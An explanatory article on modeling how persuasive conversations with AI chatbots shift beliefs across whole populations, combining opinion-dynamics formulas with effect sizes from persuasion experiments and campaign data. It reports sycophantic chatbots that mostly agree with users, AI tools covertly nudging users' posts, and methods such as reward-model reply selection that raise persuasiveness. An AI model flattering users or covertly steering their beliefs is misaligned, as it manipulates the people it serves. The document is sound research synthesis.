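# Modeling how personalized AI persuasion changes the beliefs of whole populations

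## What is being estimated, and the parts of a model

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change when they encounter other people and new information, and how those changes add up across a population. Its first mathematical models date from the 1950s and mostly covered the influence of other people, such as friends or colleagues. Later models added the mass media and political leaders. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a different kind of influence because a single system can hold separate conversations with millions of people and argue for something in each.

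An experiment can measure how far a persuasive conversation with an AI moves the person who has it. The effect of millions of such conversations is harder to estimate, because the people who have them go on to talk to others, who may pick up the new belief, ignore it, or talk them out of it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem with a tool that polishes a user's draft post and leaves it a little more favourable to one side than the user wrote it. One edited post matters little, but millions of posts nudged in the same direction might matter a good deal, depending on how users respond to one another. Estimating that effect requires a model, and the analyst must first decide which number it should produce.

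### What a model can report

Most models represent a person's opinion as a number. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, list the usual formats, which range from a yes or no, through five-point and eleven-point survey scales, to any value between 0 and 1. On that last scale, 0 might mean complete opposition to a policy and 1 complete support. Researchers call this number an opinion, an attitude or a belief, and mostly use the terms interchangeably.

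Take four people at 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is 0.5. Now suppose that each has a conversation that pushes them further the way they already lean, so that they end at 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is still 0.5. The share above the midpoint, who would vote yes in a referendum, is still a half. Yet the two pairs are now four times as far apart, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) has gone from 0.1 to 0.4. Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, keep the two kinds of change apart by tracking two quantities for a population of two groups:

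$$m = \frac{x_+ + x_-}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{x_+ - x_-}{2}$$

$x_+$ and $x_-$ are the average opinions of the two groups, so $m$ is the population's overall position and $p$ is half the distance between the two averages. In the example, $m$ stays at 0.5 while $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

The vote can also change sharply when other measures barely change. If three people's support is 0.48 and a fourth's is 0.90, and anyone above 0.5 votes in favour, raising each person's support by 0.03 moves the average only from 0.585 to 0.615 but the share in favour from one in four to everybody. An analyst forecasting a referendum and one worried about people splitting into hostile camps may therefore both be right even if they disagree about whether the same conversations mattered.

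Spread and polarization come apart too. Five people at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and so do four people at 0.15, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.85, but only the four form two camps. Starnini and colleagues give a measure, due to the economists Esteban and Ray, that can separate these cases. On a scale of length 1 it is

$$\mathrm{Pol}_\alpha = 2^{1+\alpha} \sum_{i,j} p_i^{1+\alpha}\, p_j\, |x_i - x_j|$$

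where $p_i$ is the share of people holding opinion $x_i$. With $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives twice the average distance between two randomly drawn people, and it ranks the evenly spaced five as more polarized than the two camps (0.8 against 0.7). With $\alpha = 1$, which gives extra weight to opinions that many people share, the five drop to 0.32 and the camps stay at 0.7. Starnini and colleagues doubt that any one measure will win general acceptance for such intermediate cases. A report that "polarization rose" is thus incomplete without its formula. There is a trap in the vocabulary as well: psychologists use "group polarization" for a whole group moving towards an extreme after discussion, which on the terms used here is a shift of the average.

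### Units of belief change

Experimenters mostly report individual effects in percentage points or in standard deviations, and percentage points can mean two different things.

Percentage points can refer to a share of people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people who discussed a topic with a language model were 3.5 percentage points more likely to end up aligned with the model's position than people who had no conversation. The same result is 1.48 as an odds ratio (the odds of alignment in one group divided by the odds in the other), which sounds much larger. Percentage points can also refer to steps on an attitude scale from 0 to 100, where a gain of 6 means the average answer rose by 6, possibly without anyone switching from no to yes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, puts the effect of a single AI-written message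 on policy attitudes at about 6 percentage points. An analyst has to know the outcome scale before comparing that figure with the 3.5.

Researchers express a change in standard deviations by dividing it by the standard deviation of people's answers. A move of 5 points on a 100-point scale is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, and 0.5 if it is 10. This makes studies with different questionnaires comparable, but it also makes the effect look larger where people already agree. To convert the effect into votes, researchers also need to know how many people are close to switching sides. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises support from 50% to about 58%. If only 2.3% were in favour to begin with, the same shift raises support to about 3.6%.

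Changes in polarization are also reported in standard deviations. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that side with their users, measured the difference between the chatbot's effect on people who initially leaned one way and its effect on people who leaned the other way. One of its estimates was −0.05 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.18, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time. This is not good evidence that polarization changed in either direction. When initial leanings are lopsided, this measure can also rise while polarization in the population as a whole falls.

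### People, links, an update rule and an outside persuader

Nearly every model in this field has people with opinions, links between them, and an update rule. The links determine who hears whom and often how much weight the listener gives the speaker. The update rule turns what a person has heard into that person's next opinion. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) divides models slightly differently, into functions that select whom a person meets, turn the speaker's opinion into a message, and update the listener's opinion. This division is useful for modeling AI persuasion because it separates the message from the speaker's opinion. Many models skip that step and have people transmit their opinions unaltered.

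The remaining part is an outside persuader, a source that influences people without being influenced by them. Modelers have long used such sources to represent media outlets or charismatic leaders. An AI system with a fixed aim can be represented the same way, with links to a great many people and possibly a different message on each link. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI edits what people say to one another, which has the same mathematical effect as giving everyone one extra "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes.

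### DeGroot averaging, worked for three people

The best-known update rule is the one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions that person listens to:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the trust that person $i$ puts in person $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1. A person may give some weight to their own current opinion.

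*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) uses a three-person network small enough to follow by hand. We'll call the people Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana listens equally to Ben and Cleo, Ben listens only to Ana, and Cleo listens only to Ben. Suppose all three start with a belief of 0.4, and then one conversation with an AI system moves Ana's belief to 0.7.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
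|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| Long run | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.520 |

The last row can also be calculated directly. The final shared opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights, which Golub and Jackson call influence, depend only on who listens to whom. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, each multiplied by the trust that the listener places in them. In this network, influence is 2/5 for Ana, 2/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Cleo. Ana's opinion rose by 0.3, so everyone ends up 2/5 of 0.3, or 0.12, above where they began.

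DeGroot averaging always ends in complete agreement if people hear only one another after the push and two conditions hold. Influence must be able to travel from anyone to anyone, directly or through others, and opinions must not be passed around in a fixed rhythm. If Cleo listened to Ana instead of Ben, the opinions could swap back and forth forever, but this can't happen if anyone gives even a little weight to their own current opinion. Under these conditions, a one-off push cannot cause lasting polarization, however unevenly it affects people, so an analyst who models one this way has ruled out that result before running the model. But a persuader that keeps sending opposite messages to two groups can hold them apart for as long as the messages continue. Disagreement can also last without a persuader under other rules, such as bounded confidence, in which people take in only opinions within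 a fixed distance of their own.

### Two kinds of tailoring

"Personalized persuasion" covers two practices that do different things in a model.

One is tailoring to the person: choosing the arguments, style or examples that suit the receiver while pushing everyone towards the same position. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in general, and did significantly better than humans once it had minimal personal information about the other side. The other is tailoring to the position, which shifts the position expressed towards what the receiver already believes. Michaud and Jansson write it as

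$$h = (1-\tau)\, z + \tau x$$

where $z$ is the message before tailoring, $x$ the receiver's current opinion, $h$ the message delivered, and $\tau$ the strength of the tailoring, from 0 to 1. At $\tau = 1$ people simply hear their own opinion back. Some ordinary chatbots are not far from that without anyone having designed a campaign: judging by the chatbot's first replies in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, it tended to agree with users on 26 of 30 tasks and to disagree on one.

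Suppose the persuader's position is 0.8 and two receivers, at 0.2 and 0.6, each give it a weight of 0.1. An untailored conversation moves them by 0.06 and 0.02. Tailoring to the person might raise the weight to 0.15, which would move them by 0.09 and 0.03, bringing them closer to 0.8 and to each other. Tailoring to the position with $\tau = 0.5$ keeps the weight at 0.1 but changes the messages to 0.5 for the first receiver and 0.7 for the second. This halves the untailored movement, to 0.03 and 0.01. Under plain averaging, then, tailoring to the position only reduces how far people move. It can do much more under other rules, such as those in Michaud and Jansson's model, where it can drive two groups apart even though both draw on exactly the same mix of sources, if the feedback between a person's opinion and the messages they receive is strong enough.

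### The multiplier

The direct total is how much the AI system changes a population's average belief before the people it reaches influence anyone else. In the three-person case, it is 0.3 / 3 = 0.10. The multiplier is the final change in the average divided by the direct total, here 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2. If the AI system had moved Cleo by 0.3 instead, the final change would have been 0.06 and the multiplier 0.6. If it had moved all three people by 0.3, the multiplier would have been exactly 1. Under DeGroot averaging, the multiplier is 1 whenever everyone is moved equally, on any network where beliefs settle, because the influence weights, which determine how much each person's change counts toward the final average, add up to 1.

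Opinions may drift even without the persuader, so the final change has to come from comparing two runs of the model, one with the persuader and one without. The multiplier also depends on when it is calculated. In the table, the average in round 2 is 0.15 above its starting point, so an analyst who stopped there would get a multiplier of 1.5.

A persuader that keeps acting can do more than a single push. Tsirtsis and colleagues let each person hold on to their original opinion with weight $\lambda$ and give the rest to what neighbours appear to think after the AI has edited their posts. An edit keeps a fraction $m$ of the author's opinion (a different $m$ from the group average above) and takes the rest from the AI's own neutral point. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift of the average, divided by the bias that a single round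 of edits would add to people's original opinions, is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

This exceeds 1 whenever $m(1-\lambda) > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and light edits, $m = 0.9$, it is about 1.9; with $\lambda = 0.5$ it falls to about 0.9. In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% of them using AI to edit posts about abortion, the ratio reached 8.9. The ratio is close to the multiplier but differs from it because the AI edits afresh in every round, so the ratio counts repeated pushes as well as spillover from person to person. Even with a high ratio, the final shift can be small if the first-round bias is very small. For example, at a ratio of 1.9, a first-round bias of 0.03 becomes a shift of just under 0.06.

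### Three things called a cascade

Writers on persuasion use "cascade" for at least three different events, and each needs different evidence.

Sometimes they mean only that the total is large because the campaign reached many people. If a campaign reaches 40 million of a country's 50 million adults and moves each by 0.05, its direct total is 0.04 averaged over all adults, even if none of them influences anyone else. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) makes the same distinction for content, contrasting a basketball game that millions watch on a broadcast with a post that reaches millions as people share it. The number of people reached is a poor guide to how the content spread. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) found only a weak correlation between how many people a post on the Chinese platform Weibo reached and how far it travelled from person to person, and concluded that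 direct broadcast dominates the very largest cascades. Both papers study messages, and people can pass on a message without believing it.

A multiplier well above 1 means something different, that people influencing one another have added to the persuader's direct effect. This may or may not happen in a campaign of any size. Reserving the word "cascade" for this case avoids confusion.

In tipping, a small push moves a population from one stable state to another, where it stays after the push ends. A lasting shift does not by itself show tipping. Ana's friends remain at 0.52 for good, but under DeGroot averaging any shared opinion persists, and half the push would have produced half the shift. Where a population can tip, the response is out of proportion to the push. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simulated population of 200,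 where 5 or 20 AI agents had no detectable effect but, above a threshold number of agents, the beliefs they induced sustained themselves. An analyst can check whether a change lasts in any model by removing the persuader afterward and continuing the run to see whether opinion returns to where it was.

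## Measuring how far one AI conversation moves one person

A population model starts with the individual effect, the average change that one conversation causes in one person's belief. Suppose people's average agreement with a policy is 48 out of 100 before they talk to an AI system that argues for it, and 59 afterwards. The conversation may not have caused the whole 11-point rise, because some people answer differently when asked the same question twice, and others shift because the first question made them think. Researchers therefore assign people at random to the persuasive conversation or to a control group, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. If the control group goes from 48 to 50, the individual effect is 9 points.

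The comparison needs only the second answer, but asking beforehand makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from where they began. A typical analysis fits

$$y_i^{\text{after}} = a + \tau\, T_i + b\, y_i^{\text{before}} + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s answer, $T_i$ is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $e_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The individual effect is $\tau$.

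The meaning of $\tau$ depends on what the comparison group did. Some control groups have no conversation. Others chat with an AI about a neutral subject, which also removes any effect of chatting itself. If the comparison group instead argued with a human persuader, $\tau$ is the difference between the two persuaders' effects and doesn't measure how far either one moved people. Several of the best-known figures on AI persuasion come from comparisons with human persuaders.

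### Training, prompting, size and personal data compared

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times, as some joined more than one experiment. Outside the control groups, most participants talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The outcome was agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

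A fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more. The researchers then varied the model, its instructions and the information it had about the user. In one method, a second AI system called a reward model scored at least a dozen possible replies at every turn for how persuasive they were likely to be, and the user saw only the top one.

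| What changed | Extra effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o, with new training by OpenAI | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |

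The figure for computation is less certain than the others because it comes from a trend line across models, and among commercial models alone the trend was too uncertain to show any gain. The other rows compare randomly assigned groups, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. With the reward model, even a small open-source model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

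The effective methods all made the AI produce more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose, but inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data moved individuals by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among those who initially disagreed, the effects were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

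### Voters and well-known candidates

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned American voters to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump ahead of the 2024 election. The study had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) put that at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little more than two points towards him, as Smithsonian Magazine reported, and people whose chatbot argued for their own candidate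 came to favour that candidate slightly more.

The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American). The chatbots moved voters there by about ten points. One plausible reason for the smaller effect in the United States is that Americans had already heard nearly everything about Harris and Trump, though the experiments did not test this.

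An analyst using these results has to decide who will talk to which chatbot. In the experiment, each candidate had a chatbot. If both campaigns reached similar numbers of voters in each camp, the two effects would partly cancel in the population's average, and the camps would move slightly closer together. If only one campaign had a chatbot, the average would shift.

### AI against human persuaders

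*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant either discussed one of ten UK policy questions with an AI or a human, without being told which, or chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Ordinary online workers moved it by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after a day of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters had chosen the ten questions themselves and could win up to £1,000.

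The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at a human pace, with messages of about 50 words and a wait of about a minute and a half before each. This cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

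The right number for a model depends on what the AI conversation replaces. If a campaign uses AI to reach people it would not otherwise have contacted, the relevant number is the full effect, about 14 points. If it replaces its canvassers with AI for the same voters, it gains only the difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' effect, about 6 points in this study.

The same distinction matters for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). The paper pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Every study compared AI with human persuaders, so the result means the two were about equally persuasive. An analyst who entered 0.02 as the individual effect would assume that AI persuades almost nobody, which the studies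 do not show.

The studies tested such different systems that their average is a poor forecast for any one of them, and an analyst does better to start from the single experiment closest to the case at hand. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation in the 12 estimates to real differences between studies and the rest to sampling error. Some studies used GPT-3 and others Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some showed a single message and others held a dialogue, and the topics ranged from vaccination to quiz questions. Model, format and topic together explained 82% of the differences between studies, but the researchers warn that fitting so many factors to 12 numbers can produce a good match by chance. Their search also ended in May 2025, before the contest with debaters and canvassers.

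### What personalization itself adds

Only one of the 12 estimates involved an AI that had personal information about the people it was persuading. It came from the GPT-4 experiment mentioned earlier, which *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) first reported with 820 participants. Americans debated a proposition online for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person, and in some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With that information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.7%. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), has 900 participants and nearly the same figure, 81.2%.

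The 81.2% seems to conflict with the larger trials, where information about the user added only 0.43 points, mostly because it measures more than the effect of that information. It compares GPT-4 with personal information to human opponents without it, so it also includes the effect of replacing a person with an AI. GPT-4 without the information had odds 21.9% higher than the human opponents, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the information itself raised the odds by about 49%, with a p-value of 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

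The two results look closer when both are expressed in standard deviations. A common conversion turns the odds ratio of 1.49 into about 0.22 standard deviations. The 0.43 points from the large trials come to a little under 0.02, if people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. But a p-value of 0.04 implies a wide margin of error around the 0.22, from roughly 0.01 to over 0.4, which includes the small effect from the large trials. The debates with GPT-4 are therefore compatible with personalization having either a large effect or a very small one. The large trials had enough people to distinguish between these possibilities, and their results suggest the effect is very small.

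The experiments also differed in ways that might make personalization help more in one than in the other. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Personal information may help an AI choose an argument when it has room for only one, but an AI that can make 20 claims will probably include a good one anyway. No experiment described here tests that explanation. Participants in the Salvi study also had to argue for a side the researchers assigned, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, they tended to end up closer to that side. Part of the gap between conditions may reflect people talking themselves into a position. Salvi and colleagues also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, while the other study used models up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

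A shortage of data in the large trials does not explain the difference. The AI in those experiments had the user's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it, and in later rounds also nine other facts, such as ideology, party and trust in AI. That is more than GPT-4 had in the debates. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried three ways of using the information, from adding it to the instructions to training a reward model on it, and none added more than 1 point. Psychological data such as personality might do better, but most of the evidence for that is about how persuasive people rate a message, which does not show that it changed their minds. For example, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their politics.

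Lin and colleagues' work shows how easily an analyst can overestimate the effect of personalization without a proper control. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues analyzed three experiments after the fact and identified personalization as the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment with a group that received no personalized answers, and found no significant difference. Conversations in which an AI personalizes a lot may also be ones in which the user says a lot and is already open to persuasion.

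Tailoring can make an AI less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to judge a flood-defence budget for an invented city and had an AI assistant argue against the experts. The assistant was less persuasive when it explained its points through the participant's job or hobbies than when it stated them plainly. Adding a warm tone to the tailored version made it about as persuasive as the plain one. The setting was artificial and nobody had a prior opinion, so the result is weak evidence about elections, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's personalization term must be positive.

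In all these comparisons, the AI "without personalization" still read what the user wrote and replied to it. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from knowing things about a person in advance, on top of whatever the person reveals while talking. The 2.9 and 3.6 points by which conversations beat fixed messages are better estimates of the gain from giving everyone their own conversation instead of the same text, although they also reflect longer exposure and more claims. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which reports a smaller experiment, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

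In the earlier example of tailoring to the person, personal information raised the weight a receiver gives the persuader from 0.10 to 0.15. The measured increase from 8.5 to 8.93 points is about 5%, which would raise the weight to only 0.105. A receiver at 0.2 facing a persuader at 0.8 would then move by 0.063 instead of 0.09.

### Which number to enter

A reasonable starting value for an ordinary policy question and a commercial model with no special preparation is 9.4 points, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 across all conversations. A campaign that optimizes everything might justify 15.9 points. For an American presidential candidate, the evidence better supports 2 to 4 points. The largest of these values is about eight times the smallest, so the choice of topic and system matters far more than whether the AI has a profile of the user.

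The analyst then has to fit the number to the model's opinion scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, 9.4 points is 0.094. The analyst can add 0.094 to everyone's opinion, or use the averaging rule with a weight on the persuader's position that produces the same average change. For two equal groups at 0.3 and 0.7 and a persuader at 1, that weight is 0.188.

| | Group at 0.3 | Group at 0.7 | Average | Distance between groups |
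|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Fixed step of 0.094 | 0.394 | 0.794 | 0.594 | 0.400 |
| Weight of 0.188 | 0.432 | 0.756 | 0.594 | 0.325 |

Both versions reproduce the experiment's average, but only the second brings the groups closer together. The evidence leans towards the second, since people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with an overall average of 9.4. A fixed step also pushes anyone near the end of the scale past it. An analyst studying polarization should therefore look for estimates broken down by starting opinion and check that the model reproduces both those estimates and the average.

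Differences between individuals are harder to measure than the average effect. An average shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved 9.4 points, or that one person in five moved 47 and the rest didn't move. Experiments cannot easily distinguish these cases, because nobody can be observed both with and without the conversation. If everyone starts at 30 and votes in favour above 50, the first case changes no votes and the second changes 20% of them. DeGroot averaging produces the same long-run average in both cases, provided that the people who moved are no more influential than the rest. The outcomes can differ greatly under a rule with thresholds, so the analyst should run the model with both cases.

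The 95% confidence interval for the effect of personalization, 0.22 to 0.64 points, measures how precisely the researchers know the average effect, not how much the effect varies from person to person. The effect on an individual can fall far outside this range, including for people who react badly to being profiled.

The effect also varies by topic. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one policy question to 9.6 on another. The 2025 average covers hundreds of issues, many of which participants had probably given little thought, and real campaigns do not choose their issues at random. An analyst studying a single issue should run the model across a range of effects, but when forecasting many issues, it is better to draw a separate effect for each than to give them all the average.

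### Recruited, paid and attentive

All the large trials described here measured people who had agreed to take part in a study. In the 2025 experiments on policy issues, participants first had to pass a short writing test. They could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. In the 2026 experiments, participants earned about £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. The voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but a covert campaign would not tell people this. The results also come from opinions measured minutes after the conversation, and much of the change fades within months.

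Some of these problems are smaller than they look. When the 2025 researchers reweighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. Earlier research also found that effects measured on paid online volunteers correlate strongly with effects in representative samples. The researchers think this evidence supports their ranking of methods better than it supports the absolute effect sizes. If they are right, an analyst can be fairly confident that facts add more persuasion than personal data does, but much less confident that a conversation shifts opinion by 9.4 points outside a survey.

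Reweighting by age and education cannot correct for differences in people's willingness to have the conversation. Someone who closes the chat window after one message receives almost none of the treatment these experiments measured. Multiplying 9.4 points by the number of chatbot users would assume that all of them are willing to spend nine minutes discussing a policy someone else picked.

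## From one conversation to a population: reach, attention, decay and opposition

To estimate the effect on a whole population, an analyst has to count the people who actually have the conversation, allow for fading, and subtract what the other side achieves. Before anyone influences anyone else, the sum is

$$\text{direct total} = \text{share reached} \times \text{share who engage} \times \text{individual effect} \times \text{share that lasts} - \text{opponents' direct total}$$

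The campaign reaches a person when its text message, advertisement or app gets to them. The person engages when they have a conversation long enough to resemble the ones in the experiments.

Suppose a campaign contacts half of an electorate and one in ten of those people, or 5% of the electorate, has a conversation. If each conversation moves opinion by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If a third of the effect lasts a month, about 0.17 points remain. Later sections reuse these illustrative numbers. The 10 points and the third are close to measured values, but the 5% is a round number that no campaign described here has come near by contacting voters.

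If opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points and the electorate is evenly split, the initial 0.5-point shift raises support from 50% to 50.8%. Once the shift decays to 0.17 points, support is about 50.3%. That could decide a very close vote but would not change the result of most others. For a well-known presidential candidate, a conversation moves opinion by closer to 3 points, so the same campaign produces a shift of 0.15 points at first and 0.05 later.

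The individual effect in the formula has to be the average among people who engage, who may not resemble the electorate. Suppose supporters move 2 points and opponents move 10, so the average across an evenly split electorate is 6. If four out of five people who answer the campaign's message are supporters, the average among those who answer is only 3.6.

### How many people answer

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit people for political conversations with a chatbot. One advertisement offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

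Campaigns that text voters have had similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Over 10,000 replied, as Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* includes figures from Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting.

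| Channel | Contacts | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 conversations of two or more messages | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin texts | over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 replies | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | not given | not given | 1.7% |

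Vector Political also told NPR that 5 to 10% of the people it texts respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If both figures are right, between 0.5% and 2% of the people it texts have something like the conversations in the experiments. The company sells this service, so it has no reason to understate these figures. The response rate is hard to reconcile with the company's own totals unless it texted each person several times or left very short exchanges out of its count of conversations.

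If a campaign texted every voter and 1% replied, the effect in the running example would fall to 0.1 points at first and 0.03 after a month, even if every reply led to a full conversation. Reaching 5% of voters would take a different channel, such as an assistant that people already use.

### How much is left after a month

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues contacted participants in their election experiments again a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the effect remained. In the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on policy issues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

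The share of an effect that lasts can depend on the survey question. In an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people, Chen and colleagues averaged three survey items and found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. On one of those items, about college tuition fees, support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 at the follow-up, so 38% of the effect remained. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case faded at almost exactly the same rate as the chatbot's. This gives no reason to assume that opinion changes last longer when they come from conversation than when they come from other means.

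A single follow-up cannot show whether an effect shrinks by the same proportion every week or drops quickly and then levels off. If a third of the 0.5-point effect in the running example remains after four weeks and the effect keeps shrinking at that rate, 1/729 of the original, or 0.0007 points, remains after 24 weeks. If the effect levels off at a third, 0.17 points remain. Earlier research supports both patterns. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which effects fell by about half over ten days and then held steady for up to a month, as well as studies of campaign advertising and other topics that found rapid decay. In the paper's three experiments, the effect of a short partisan article or video clip could persist for about a week, though the evidence was firmer for some outcomes than for others.

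For an election forecast, the analyst should therefore apply the decay from each conversation's date to polling day. For a forecast a year ahead, running the model with both shapes is safer, because no AI experiment described here followed people for that long.

### Repeated conversations

Suppose each week's conversation adds a shift of $a$ and a share $r$ of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. Just after the $n$th conversation, the total is

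$$a + ar + ar^2 + \dots + ar^{n-1} = a\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

which settles at $a/(1-r)$ as $n$ grows. Steady decay to a third over four weeks means $r \approx 0.76$, so the total settles at about 4.2 times a single dose. After eight weeks it is already 89% of the way there. If the same 5% of the electorate had a 10-point conversation every week, the direct total would rise from 0.5 points to about 2.1.

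The formula implies that each of those people would have moved up 42 points, which is impossible for someone who starts at 70 on a scale that ends at 100. It also assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. Baum and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a second exposure to partisan news had less effect than the first, and other work in which repetition had no further effect. An AI that brings new facts each time might do better until it eventually runs out of good ones.

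The formula can also underestimate the total. If a third of every dose lasts indefinitely, the total keeps growing by about $a/3$ a week until something else stops it.

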